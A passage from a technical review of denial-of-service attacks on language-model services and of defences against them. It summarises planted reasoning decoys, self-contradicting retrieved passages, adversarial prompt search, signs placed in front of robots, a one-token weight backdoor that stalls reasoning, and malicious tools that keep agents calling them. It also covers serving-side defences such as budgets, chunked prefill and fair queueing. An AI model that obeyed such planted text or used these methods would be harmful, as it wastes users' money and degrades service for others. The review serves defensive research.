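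The main attack used Markov decision process problems. A second language model wrote variations of the problem, and a search kept those that produced the most reasoning. The planted text also gave the target model a plausible reason to solve the problem without discussing it in the answer.

The main tests covered nine models and three collections of questions. FreshQA asks about facts and supplies long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD supplies short passages, and MuSR consists of stories that require several steps of deduction. These are the results behind the headline increases of 13, 46 and 12 times:

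| Questions | Model | Reasoning tokens, ordinary | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 91% to 95% |
| SQuAD | o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 100% to 100% |
| MuSR, locating objects | o4-mini | 290 | 3,530 | 12 times | 54% to 46% |

The planted problem added about 330 input tokens. With it, o1 used nearly the same amount of reasoning on every dataset, between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens, so the increase was largest on SQuAD, whose questions normally need little reasoning.

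Most accuracy changes were small, and almost all answers stayed on the user's topic. However, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% on MuSR's murder mysteries, a difference of only about seven questions. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew little on MuSR, to at most twice its usual length. The experiments counted tokens and did not measure delay.

These tests used the same planted text for every page, but text written to fit a particular page worked better. On FreshQA, the optimised version made GPT-5 write 27.7 times as many reasoning tokens, 15,500 instead of 560, with accuracy unchanged at 86%. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning increased 23.3 times, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, and its answers more often mentioned the planted problem.

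### Images, coding agents and newer models

Images had much smaller effects. Kumar and colleagues added distracting details, such as an unusual art style or facts in another language, to pictures of everyday objects. Reasoning increased 2.7 times on Kimi K2.6, 2.2 times on GPT-5 and 1.5 times on Claude Sonnet 5. These are rough estimates because the experiment used only 15 ordinary and 15 altered images.

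For coding agents, they planted problems in skill files, in the README files that describe a project, and in the code itself. Skill files had the largest effect on all three agents:

| Agent | Model | Increase in reasoning tokens, skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 times |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.6 | 12.7 times |

The abstract reports an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, but the largest average in the results is 12.7 times, which is also the figure in the introduction and conclusion. Individual runs can be much worse. In one OpenCode run that created a blackjack game, reasoning tokens rose from 215 to 9,693, a 45-fold increase.

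Counting only reasoning tokens also understates the added computation for agents. Claude Code's output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, a larger increase than in its reasoning tokens, because agents wrote extra programs to solve the planted problem. All the requested software still passed its unit tests, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed a problem.

Newer models did not resist the attack better. On FreshQA, attacked requests used 2,180 reasoning tokens with o3-mini and 3,610 with GPT-5, which came out seven months later. Among Anthropic's models, the number rose from 1,710 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3,900 with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. This is reasonable for o3-mini and GPT-5, because both used about 560 reasoning tokens without the attack. The Claude models are compared only on their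 totals under attack, so some of the difference could come from Fable 5 reasoning longer in general.

### Contradictions in a document collection

A planted problem can look out of place in an encyclopedia article. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead planted passages that contradict themselves. They targeted retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and gives the model the best matches along with the question. The attacker needs write access to a few documents and the ability to query the system.

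Each passage makes several claims about the same number and states how many of them are true. The evidence in the passage supports a different count, so no interpretation fits the whole passage, and the model rechecks the claims repeatedly. A search then rewrites the passage's style to encourage more checking. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the contradiction alone raised the average number of reasoning tokens from 1,549 to 7,446, and the complete method raised it to 10,721.

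Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of two collections. Under attack, the average number of reasoning tokens rose by a factor of between 5.32, for GPT-5.1, and 24.72, for Qwen-Plus. They also report increases of 12.7 to 43.5 times from the same experiments, calculated by averaging the increases for individual questions. If one question normally takes 100 tokens, another takes 1,000, and both take 5,000 under attack, total use rises 9.1 times, but the average of the two increases, 50 and 5, is 27.5. The lower figures therefore better reflect the total bill.

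Accuracy rose in every test. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 50% to 75% on one collection. This is probably because one of the contradictory claims contains the correct number, so the results don't show that accuracy would hold up if the contradictory passage lacked the answer. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a separate passage for each question, and the system retrieved it every time. An attacker who didn't know the questions in advance would probably succeed less often.

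### Search through a public interface

*ThinkTrap* describes a more direct attack, in which a user sends prompts to a service and sees only the replies. The prompts contain no real task, so there is no correct answer to preserve.

The search looks for a combination of 20 tokens that produces a long output. It represents the whole prompt as 20 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into a vector for each token. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token gives the prompt. After each reply, the search shifts towards the numbers that produced longer outputs. Searching 20 numbers takes far fewer queries than searching the thousands in each token's vector.

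The experiments covered eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with output capped at 4,096 tokens. On four of them, the search reached outputs of about that length after using 10,000 tokens, which cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents for Gemini. That budget covers fewer than three full-length outputs, which suggests that these models already gave long replies to many strange prompts. The attack also worked on Llama 3.2, which is not a reasoning model.

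The researchers measured only output length on the commercial services. They tested delays on their own servers, so the abstract's claim that throughput can fall to 1% of normal does not describe a commercial service. One server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, with an output cap of 32,768 tokens. It received ten attack prompts a minute, each taking about four minutes to process. After 80 prompts, memory use on the fullest card had risen from at most 4 GB to 8 GB, and many requests began to fail.

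*ThinkTrap* reports that a cap of 128 tokens prevented the slowdown on this server, but a cap of 256 did not. This probably reflects the server's low capacity more than a weakness of caps. Ten 256-token outputs a minute come to only 43 tokens a second. By the roofline formula, one H100 running Llama-3.1-8B can generate more than 5,000 tokens a second for a batch of 32 short requests.

### Signs in front of a robot

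Some robots use a model that processes camera images and text to decide what to do. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026), the attacker places a readable sign in the camera's view, combining text such as a calculation, an ethical dilemma and instructions about how to respond. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's software, but does need another model to develop the text.

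To save time, the search generated only the first 32 tokens of most replies and scored them on words that tend to begin long replies, such as "analysis" and "ethical". This score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Han and colleagues digitally added the four best texts to 3,000 road images and measured the response time of three models. Response time increased by up to 2.24 times on Kimi-VL, 3.11 times on Qwen3-VL and 6.96 times on Gemma 3. The search for the texts had used Gemma 3, so the results for the other two models are better evidence of what would happen with an unknown model. Random text of a similar kind barely changed response times.

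They also printed a sign and placed it about two metres from a camera on a stationary robot indoors:

| Model | Increase in response time | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 4.74 times | 4.85 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.06 times | 2.71 times |
| Gemma 3 | 2.03 times | 2.08 times |

The test did not measure whether the robot's decision stayed correct. In one example with a road image, the response took 8.2 seconds with random text and 47.7 seconds with the optimised text. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 114 metres in 8.2 seconds, so this model would be too slow for immediate steering even without an attack. The attack's added delay matters more for slower decisions, such as planning a route through a building.

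When Han and colleagues displayed prompts from OverThink and ThinkTrap in images, the prompts had almost no effect on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL. An attack that works well as text can therefore fail when the model has to read it from an image.

### A backdoor that keeps the model reasoning

An attacker who can change a model's weights before a company installs it can prolong its reasoning more reliably. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, looked for an input vector that makes words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely at the end of each reasoning step. The model then keeps reconsidering and never reaches an answer.

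Users send text rather than vectors, and replacing the optimised vector with the nearest real token's vector removed the effect. The researchers therefore replaced one rare token's vector in the model with the optimised one. Anyone who knows the token can trigger the behaviour by including it in a prompt.

The experiments tested four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of mathematics questions. With the trigger, every response reached the cap of 4,000 tokens. Without the backdoor, average response lengths ranged from 525 to 1,631 tokens. Response times rose from 14–47 seconds to 106–120 seconds. Further tests with a cap of 20,000 tokens had nearly the same success rate, so the backdoor can keep a model reasoning well beyond 4,000 tokens.

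A triggered request gets no finished answer. On ordinary requests, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 10 in tests with 43 to 50 questions each. Most of this is probably chance, because the model doesn't use the altered vector to process a prompt that doesn't contain the token. Tests with 500 questions per collection found little change. A company could detect the alteration by comparing the weights with the original release, unless the supplier had also fine-tuned the rest of the model.

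### Long chains of tool calls

A malicious tool can make an agent generate far more tokens than a single response allows. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The attacker controls the tool's server but has no special access to the model or the user's prompt.

The altered tool delays its result by presenting the task as a procedure with several stages. At each stage, the agent has to call the tool again with a long piece of text as input. If the text is incomplete, the tool returns an instruction to repeat the stage. After the last stage, the tool returns the genuine result, so the agent can still complete the user's task.

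Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulator, with a cap of 16,384 output tokens per turn. Mistral Large had the largest increase, with average output rising 658-fold, from 87 to 57,255 tokens per query. The smallest increase was 65.5-fold. Llama-3.3-70B went from 260 to 81,830 tokens, which takes at least five turns under that cap. It both showed the targeted behaviour and completed the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%.

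The 658-fold increase is in output tokens, although the abstract describes it as a rise in cost. Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own GPUs, so they had no bills to compare. They also measured energy use, which rose 100- to 560-fold.

Dong, Lu and colleagues found much smaller increases when they put the same idea into an OpenClaw skill and tested it on commercial models. Across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, median input tokens per request rose by a factor of 2.74 to 16.40. The increases were smaller partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request already sends long instructions to the model several times, so the baseline is much higher than 87 tokens. The agents also had general-purpose tools, and some wrote a short script to produce the required text instead of generating it token by token. Others used many tokens on failed attempts, so even runs that never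 completed the task could be expensive.

How much a user notices depends on the interface. OpenClaw's chat window shows the tool calls, while its terminal interface may show only short progress messages. Scheduled tasks can run with nobody watching, but Dong, Lu and colleagues switched them off in their tests to avoid unexpected bills.

The size of the increase can be a poor guide to the amount of extra work:

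| Attack | Model | Ordinary tokens | Tokens under attack | Increase | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problem, SQuAD | o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 7,280 |
| Planted contradiction | Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 times | 53,413 |
| Backdoor, 4,000-token cap | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 525 | 4,000 | 7.6 times | 3,475 |
| Malicious tool | Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 57,168 |

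The contradiction and the malicious tool caused almost the same amount of extra output, although one increase is 25 times and the other 658.

### Budgets for reasoning

The simplest defence is to limit reasoning tokens, but a hard problem can need more reasoning than an attack causes. A 5,000-token limit would have cut off o1 on every attacked question in the main OverThink tests, but also on a typical Olympiad problem, which took 6,259 tokens.

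In the backdoor experiments, before the researchers altered the models, the 4,000-token cap cut off between 0% and 14% of responses to ordinary mathematics questions, depending on the model and the collection. Two models reached the cap on 7% of questions from the easiest level of one collection. A user whose response was cut off would have waited for all 4,000 tokens and received no final answer.

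A strict limit can also harm the victim of an attack. In OverThink, the user is honest and only the retrieved page is malicious. If the model reaches the limit while working on the planted problem, the user pays for the reasoning and may get an empty reply. The application could retry without the retrieved page, but this takes more time and may remove information needed to answer the question.

Asking the model to reason less is a milder defence, but less reliable. With o1's reasoning effort set to low, OverThink raised reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens, and with it set to high, from 810 to 10,180. Low effort halved the total under attack, but the relative increase was slightly larger. In the *CODE* experiments, telling the model to be concise or to stay within a stated number of tokens reduced the increases, but reasoning was still 2.1 to 14.6 times the usual amount. Accuracy mostly stayed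 close to its level without the defence. Instructions to be brief did not stop the backdoored models from reaching the cap every time.

A service can also set the token budget for each request. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the necessary effort from the user's question alone, because an attacker who controls a web page can make the whole context look difficult. If a service allowed ten times the usual 160 tokens for a SQuAD question, token use on o1 could increase at most 10 times, rather than 46 times. However, the question alone may not be enough to estimate the effort, since the reasoning needed to answer "Is this proof correct?" depends on the proof.

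For robots, Han and colleagues propose a time limit with a fallback, such as a smaller model that returns only a decision. They didn't test this. The limit would keep the delay predictable, but the robot would use its weaker model in difficult situations as well as during attacks.

### Limits on steps

Capping the output of each step does little against a malicious tool, because the tool's responses can always trigger another step. Limiting only the number of steps still permits too many tokens. Ten steps of up to 16,384 tokens allow 163,840 output tokens, twice the average that Llama-3.3-70B generated under attack. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and every step adds the maximum, the model also receives about 837,000 input tokens in total.

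A budget for the whole task, counting both input and output, limits the cost directly. Dong, Lu and colleagues argue for controls on the cumulative behaviour of each skill. For instance, a tool that normally uses about 100 output tokens per call could trigger a warning at several thousand, long before the agent reached a general limit. Such a rule would suit simple tools like a weather lookup better than a code interpreter, since a legitimate debugging session can involve dozens of calls and long error messages.

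When the budget runs out, the agent could ask the user whether to continue. This lets legitimate long tasks continue if someone is there to answer, but an unattended overnight job would stop partway, possibly after changing only some of the files.

### Filters for incoming text

Filters are meant to remove malicious text before the model reasons about it. Most are designed to detect harmful requests or attempts to override instructions, and a mathematics problem is neither. Kumar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, and none flagged the planted problems. Zhou and colleagues found that standard prompt filters and monitors of the agent's behaviour seldom detected the malicious tools.

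Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o filter MuSR stories, removing everything irrelevant to the question. When the planted problem was written to fit the story, reasoning fell to 0.8 times its normal level, but accuracy also fell, from 60% to 30% (the accompanying text gives 40%). The filter had probably removed clues along with the problem. With the general version of the planted problem, reasoning stayed at six times its normal level and accuracy fell to zero.

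Paraphrasing the story worked better. Reasoning fell to 1.5 times the normal level for the fitted text and 0.5 times for the general one, with accuracies of 40% and 50%. These accuracy figures are very uncertain. In the same test, accuracy rose from 60% to 100% when an attack was run with no defence, which suggests a very small sample.

For document collections, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that scores how trustworthy each passage is. The attack still caused increases of 4 to 8.4 times, because most of the contradictory passages got through. Accuracy under attack was 6 to 11 percentage points lower with the filter than without it on four of the five models, and 1 point lower on DeepSeek-V3.2. Filtering is difficult here because honest sources often contradict one another, and a careful answer may depend on reading both.

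### Taking turns

A service can also pause long requests to let others run, then resume them later. *ThinkTrap* tested this on a server with eight Ascend 910B processors running a 70-billion-parameter model. Each request could generate a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, before the server saved its state and moved it behind the other waiting requests.

This kept the service usable when a single user attacked it with ten prompts a minute. A detector for repeated four-token sequences delayed the collapse only slightly, because the outputs repeated ideas more than exact words. The detector also slowed the server a little from the start.

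Taking turns harms a request to solve a hard mathematics problem less than a strict cap does, because the model can still finish its answer. But the honest user waits through every interruption, and *ThinkTrap* found much lower throughput for such requests. Taking turns also works less well when many accounts attack at once, because their requests fill the queue and everyone else waits longer for a turn.

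## Experiments on servers shared by many users

Even without an attacker, requests on a shared server routinely delay one another, because prefill and decode normally run on the same GPU and a long prefill takes far longer than a decode step.

### Long prompts that interrupt other users

Suppose an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B is generating replies for 32 users with short contexts, at about 6 ms per step, when another user submits a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Prefill takes at least 4.3 seconds. If the server runs the prefill in one piece, the 32 users get no output during that time, when each would otherwise have received about 700 tokens.

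In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) call this a generation stall. They recorded stalls of several seconds when vLLM ran the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B on two A100s. Running the prefill in the same step as other users' decoding doesn't help, because the step then lasts as long as the prefill. Such mixed steps took up to 28.3 times as long as steps with decoding alone.

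A follow-up question in a conversation slows other users' requests much less if the server still has the earlier text in its cache. In *Not All Prefills Are Equal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with 200 requests decoding. A full prefill of 1,024 tokens slowed decoding by 48%, while one that reused cached text slowed it by only 2%. The second prefill probably contained far fewer new tokens, since processing 1,024 new tokens takes at least as much arithmetic with cached context as without it. A full prefill of 32,000 tokens made decoding three to four times as slow.

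The delay can also spread between GPUs. *Prorsa* (2026) describes a set-up for training agents in which 16 groups of requests ran in parallel on DeepSeek-V3.2. A single prefill could hold up decoding in all the other groups, which left the GPUs idle 36% to 60% of the time.

### Splitting long prefills

Chunked prefill divides a long prompt into pieces. At each step, the server first processes one token for every request that is already decoding, then fills the rest of a fixed token budget with a piece of a waiting prompt. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the 100,000-token prompt in the example takes about 50 steps. Based on operation counts, the first step takes about 34 ms and the last about 140 ms, because later pieces attend to more text. The other users' replies slow down considerably for more than four seconds but don't stop.

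Agrawal and colleagues tested the two parts of this method separately on Yi-34B, with 128 requests and a budget of 1,024 tokens. The table shows the median time to first token and the 99th-percentile gap between tokens, both in seconds.

| Scheduling | First token, chats | Gap, chats | First token, scientific papers | Gap, scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefills mixed with decoding | 0.53 | 0.68 | 3.78 | 1.38 |
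| Split prefills, not mixed with decoding | 1.04 | 0.17 | 5.38 | 0.20 |
| Split prefills mixed with decoding | 0.76 | 0.14 | 3.90 | 0.17 |

Compared with mixing in whole prefills, the complete method cut the longest gaps between tokens to about a fifth of their length for chats and an eighth for papers. The median wait for the first token rose by 43% for chats and 3% for papers. Splitting prefills into pieces of 512 tokens increased prefill time by up to 25%, while pieces of 2,048 tokens added almost nothing. Within fixed limits on the gaps between tokens, the method let one A100 running Mistral-7B serve up to 2.6 times as many requests as vLLM did at the time.

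Splitting a long prefill doesn't directly benefit the user who sent the prompt, because the first token arrives later than it would after an uninterrupted prefill. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) explain that splitting helps on a busy server, where mixed steps keep the GPU occupied and shorten the queue. They compared vLLM with SGLang, another open-source serving program, on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. By default, SGLang split long prefills on this GPU, but the older version of vLLM they used did not. At the load where the two programs differed most in capacity, turning on splitting in vLLM removed 78% of the difference.

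The remaining difference in throughput at that load was only 4.6%, yet vLLM's median time to first token was still 12.3 times as long. Requests were arriving slightly faster than vLLM could finish them, so its queue grew throughout the test. If a server can handle only 95% of the requests it receives, a request that arrives after ten minutes waits about half a minute, and one that arrives after an hour waits about three minutes. A few compute-heavy requests can therefore cause long waits on a server that is already close to its limit, even if they use only a small share of its capacity.

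### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Chunked prefill still makes decoding slower while a long prompt is in progress. A service can avoid this by running prefill and decoding on different GPUs. After prefill, the first GPU sends the KV cache to the second.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, use a 13-billion-parameter model to illustrate the possible gain from running prefill and decode on separate GPUs. An A100 that handled both phases could serve 1.6 requests a second within the latency limits. One that did only prefill could serve 5.6, and one that did only decode could serve 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve 10 requests a second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU that handled both phases.

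In tests with chat requests, DistServe handled 2.0 to 4.6 times as many requests per GPU as vLLM while keeping 90% of them within the latency limits. The headline figure of 7.4 times comes from a comparison with DeepSpeed-MII, which used chunked prefill. Another headline figure, meeting latency limits 12.6 times as strict, comes from a comparison with vLLM on summarization. Sending the cache between GPUs took less than 0.1% of total time, even for a 175-billion-parameter model, because Zhong and colleagues arranged the phases so that the transfers used fast links within each machine.

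Separating prefill from decode can fail badly on unsuitable hardware. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that long prompts raised the 99th percentile of decode delay about 4.9-fold on a server that handled both phases. When the phases were separated within that one machine, a load that had taken seconds no longer finished, and even 30 short requests were still running after six minutes. The paper concludes that separation needs several machines with a fast connection for the cache.

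*From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) points out that vLLM's documentation doesn't say separation will increase throughput. The direct benefit is that operators can control the two kinds of delay independently. Throughput gains in large systems also depend on routing, batching, cache reuse and the number of machines assigned to each phase.

Conversations add further work. The decode machine holds the keys and values of the model's last reply, but in the usual design it can't send them back to the prefill machine. When the user asks a follow-up question, the prefill machine therefore has to process that reply again and transfer the cache once more. In *Not All Prefills Are Equal*, Li and colleagues let the decode machine process some follow-up questions, depending on load and on which delay the operator cares about most. This cut the time to first token by about 68% for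 the second and later turns.

Separating prefill from decode also doesn't create more room for long outputs. Agrawal and colleagues note that only the decode machines store the cache over time, so much of the prefill machines' memory goes unused.

### Long outputs while memory is free

Long outputs affect other users differently. In the tests of *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, *LoopLLM* raised other users' time to first token by only 3% to 5.7%. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with vLLM on an L40S GPU with 48 GB of memory, in batches of 16 requests, and 50% to 75% of the requests were attacks.

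The effect is small because, with continuous batching, a long request keeps only one of the 16 places while short requests continue to enter and leave the others.

Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the average delay that one long request adds to another user's time to first token:

$$\text{added delay} \leq \frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

Here $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time to process the long request's prompt and $B$ is the number of places in the batch. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 ms, the added delay is at most 6.25 ms. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the output.

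The formula holds only if cache memory is available and the server's utilisation stays below $1 - 1/B$, or about 94% with 16 places. Long outputs can break both conditions. A request that generates 8,000 tokens at 40 ms each runs for 320 seconds. If one such request arrives every ten seconds, the server needs 32 places for them on average, twice as many as it has. Output length therefore matters unless long requests are rare enough to leave places and memory for other users.

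Other users' replies also slowed by about 5 ms, or 7%, per output token, because the long requests' caches make every step take longer. Measurements inside the GPU showed that attention took longer as the cache grew, while the parts of the computation that don't read the cache took the same time as before.

### When the cache fills up

vLLM hands out the shared cache memory in small blocks, and a running request takes another block whenever its output has filled the last one. Enough long requests can use up the pool while the GPU still has arithmetic capacity to spare.

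New requests then have to wait. vLLM admits them in order of arrival by default, so if the first request in the queue needs more blocks than are free, the requests behind it wait too. A one-line question can therefore wait behind a long document even when there is room for the question. This is called head-of-line blocking, and chunked prefill doesn't prevent it because a prompt takes up the same amount of memory whether the server processes it in one piece or in many.

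Requests that are already running can also run out of memory. When one of them needs a block and none is free, vLLM preempts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. When that request resumes, current versions recompute its cache instead of reloading it. If memory is still short, the server may preempt the request again and repeat the same work. A server that spends much of its time redoing work is said to be thrashing. Because vLLM preempts the newest request first, it tends to protect long requests that have been running for a while and remove short ones that have just started.

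SGLang can block new requests even earlier. It reserves memory for the output that each running request may still produce, up to 4,096 tokens per request. If the pool holds 100,000 tokens, 24 new requests with large output limits can reserve 98,304 of them before generating anything. Reserving memory this way makes preemption less likely, but the server may block a request while most of its memory is still empty.

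### Measured slowdowns

Wang and colleagues' attack, Fill and Squeeze, keeps the cache close to full, which repeatedly causes blocking and preemption. They tested it on private servers, with short instructions as the normal traffic. The next table gives the average time to first token for normal users on vLLM. The third column shows the result for whichever of three earlier attacks caused the longest wait. The last column shows the result for Fill and Squeeze combined with one of those attacks, ExtendAttack, which makes models reason at length.

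| Model | Normal traffic only | Worst earlier attack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 1.80 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

The abstract reports a slowdown of 75 to 742 times relative to normal traffic. These figures are for the ordinary-text version on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The corresponding slowdown for DeepSeek-R1 was 68 times.

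The advantage over earlier attacks is much smaller. The combined version caused waits 20 times as long as the strongest earlier attack on Qwen3-8B, 10 times as long on Gemma3-12B and 1.2 times as long on DeepSeek-R1. On DeepSeek-R1, the ordinary-text version did less harm than ExtendAttack alone. Wang and colleagues report an average slowdown 20 to 280 times that of existing attacks, but the upper end probably reflects comparisons with Engorgio, which hardly changed the waiting time in these tests.

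The earlier attacks did far more damage on shared servers than the 3% to 5.7% increase suggests. *LoopLLM* made normal users of Qwen3-8B wait 12 times as long for the first token and caused 1,104 preemptions. Continuous batching protected other users only until the long outputs filled the cache.

Waits also differed greatly between users. On Qwen3-8B, the ordinary-text version raised the 99th percentile wait to 400 seconds while the average was 11, so most users waited far less than the slowest 1%. On Gemma3-12B, the 99th percentile was 168 seconds and the average was 98, so long waits were common. Time per output token rose less, by 2.4 to 5.6 times relative to normal traffic.

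Blocking in the queue probably caused more of the waiting than recomputation did. On Gemma3-12B, *LoopLLM* caused 3,414 preemptions and an average wait of 3.5 seconds, while the ordinary-text version of Fill and Squeeze caused only 1,367 preemptions but an average wait of 98 seconds.

SGLang was sometimes easier to overload with simple attacks. On Gemma3-12B, the average wait was 267 seconds under *LoopLLM* and 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the memory that SGLang reserves for future output.

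None of the attacks increased the wait on Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a context limit of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to stop early. The model supports much longer contexts, so the limit was probably a setting in the test. An operator could set the same limit, but the service would then have to refuse long documents.

### Larger fleets

All the attack experiments ran on one machine with up to eight GPUs. When Wang and colleagues kept the attack's strength fixed and spread the model over more GPUs, the cache grew and became harder to fill. Going from two GPUs to four greatly shortened the waits, and with eight the attack no longer worked. A stronger attack, using more tokens, might still have succeeded.

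The researchers also observed a commercial service that ran a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two eight-GPU servers. They did not attack it, because this could have disrupted real users. Ordinary traffic filled at most 63% of the cache, so the observation doesn't show how such a service behaves when memory runs out.

A large fleet has more memory and can send new requests away from a full server. Suppose a service has 100 identical servers and long requests have filled five of them. If the service assigns requests at random, 5% of new requests reach a full server. The median wait stays normal, but the 99th percentile could rise to minutes. If the service checks free memory first, almost all new requests avoid the full servers. Requests already running on those servers still slow down. When a user with a conversation cached on one of them asks a follow-up question, the service may have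 to either make the user wait for that server or repeat the prefill on another.

Limits on each customer also become more effective as the fleet grows. An H100 running Llama-3.1-8B can cache about 488,000 tokens, or roughly 15 requests of 32,768 tokens. A customer allowed to run ten such requests at once could fill two thirds of a single GPU's cache, but less than 1% of the total across 100 GPUs. This protection depends on spreading the requests across GPUs and recognising when several accounts belong to the same customer. There must also be spare capacity at the busiest time of day, when normal requests already fill much of the cache.

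### Fair queueing by tokens served

Many services limit how many requests a user may send per minute. This doesn't account for the size of a request, and it can turn users away while GPUs are idle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed the Virtual Token Counter, which tracks how much work the server has done for each user. If a user has received $n_p$ input tokens and $n_q$ output tokens of service, the counter is

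$$w_p n_p + w_q n_q$$

The output weight $w_q$ is higher than the input weight $w_p$ because each output token takes more server time. With weights of 1 and 2, a user with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens has a counter of 5,000. Whenever there is room for another request, the server takes one from the waiting user with the lowest counter. A user who sends thousands of requests therefore mostly delays their own later requests.

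The server updates the counters after every decode step, so it doesn't need output lengths in advance. When a user returns after a quiet period, the server raises their counter to at least the lowest counter among waiting users. Otherwise, someone could stay inactive for a day and then take over the server until their counter caught up.

If two users both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive during it differs by at most

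$$2\max(w_p L,\ w_q M)$$

where $L$ is the longest permitted prompt and $M$ is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. One of Sheng and colleagues' test servers had room for 10,000 tokens. With the weights above, the difference could never exceed the equivalent of 20,000 output tokens, however long the overload lasted. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee less than half of this difference if it never preempts requests and always uses free memory.

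For a user with no requests waiting or running, the delay before the server starts their next request is at most

$$\frac{2(n-1)\max(w_p L,\ w_q M)}{a}$$

where $n$ is the number of users and $a$ is the server's lowest processing rate in weighted tokens per second. With ten users and a rate of 2,000, the limit on that small server is three minutes. Other users can't push the delay beyond this by sending more requests, but three minutes is still far too long for a chat.

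The Virtual Token Counter took about 100 lines of code. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, every other method they tried was unfair on at least one workload. The counter decides only which request starts next. It doesn't stop a long request that is already running or prevent that request's cache from slowing the other replies. Wang and colleagues expect fair queueing to remove most head-of-line blocking, but warn that a strict version could leave honest users with long documents waiting indefinitely.

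Token counts also measure work imperfectly. *Equinox* (2025) argues that many short requests and a few long ones can have the same total number of tokens and still deserve different treatment. For each user, it keeps one counter for the service they experience, including delay, and another for how efficiently their requests use the GPU.

### Letting small requests pass, and memory quotas

A server can avoid head-of-line blocking by looking past the first request in the queue, or by limiting how much memory each user can hold. Suppose the server's cache has room for 100,000 tokens. User A sends four requests that need 24,000 tokens each and run for five minutes. Just afterwards, user B sends a request that needs 6,000 tokens, and then users C, D and E each send one that needs 1,000. For simplicity, each request takes up its full space from the start.

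| Rule | B waits | C, D and E wait | A's last request finishes after | Free cache once the others have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | 4,000 tokens |
| Small requests may pass | 5 min | No wait | 5 min | 1,000 tokens |
| Quota of 50,000 tokens per user | No wait | No wait | 10 min | 43,000 tokens |

Letting small requests pass helps C, D and E without delaying A, but B still has to wait. If small requests keep arriving, they could take all the space that frees up, and B might never start. An attacker could also send small requests to cause this.

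The quota lets everyone start at once, but A's work takes twice as long. One of A's waiting requests would fit in the free 43,000 tokens, but the quota leaves that space empty in case another user needs it. Sheng and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Their fairness guarantee is tighter when each user's memory is limited, but the server may then have idle memory while requests wait.

Real requests take up more space as they generate output, so the quota becomes more useful. If small requests may pass and there is room for only 1,000 more tokens, A's four requests fill it after generating 250 tokens each. vLLM would then preempt the newest request, which belongs to C, D or E. The quota keeps A's requests from growing into space the others need. Preempting the request with the largest cache, rather than the newest, would also protect small requests, but the server would redo more work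 for honest users with long contexts.

Wang and colleagues recommend setting quotas per paying customer rather than per account, because A could otherwise double the allowance by opening a second account. They leave measuring these defences to later work. Some indirect evidence suggests that changing the order of the queue helps. SGLang first admits the request with the most text already in the cache, and Anwar and Keshvadi found that vLLM's 95th-percentile time to first token was 2.4 to 6.4 times as long as SGLang's at equal throughput. The order of admission is the most likely explanation, though they didn't test it separately.

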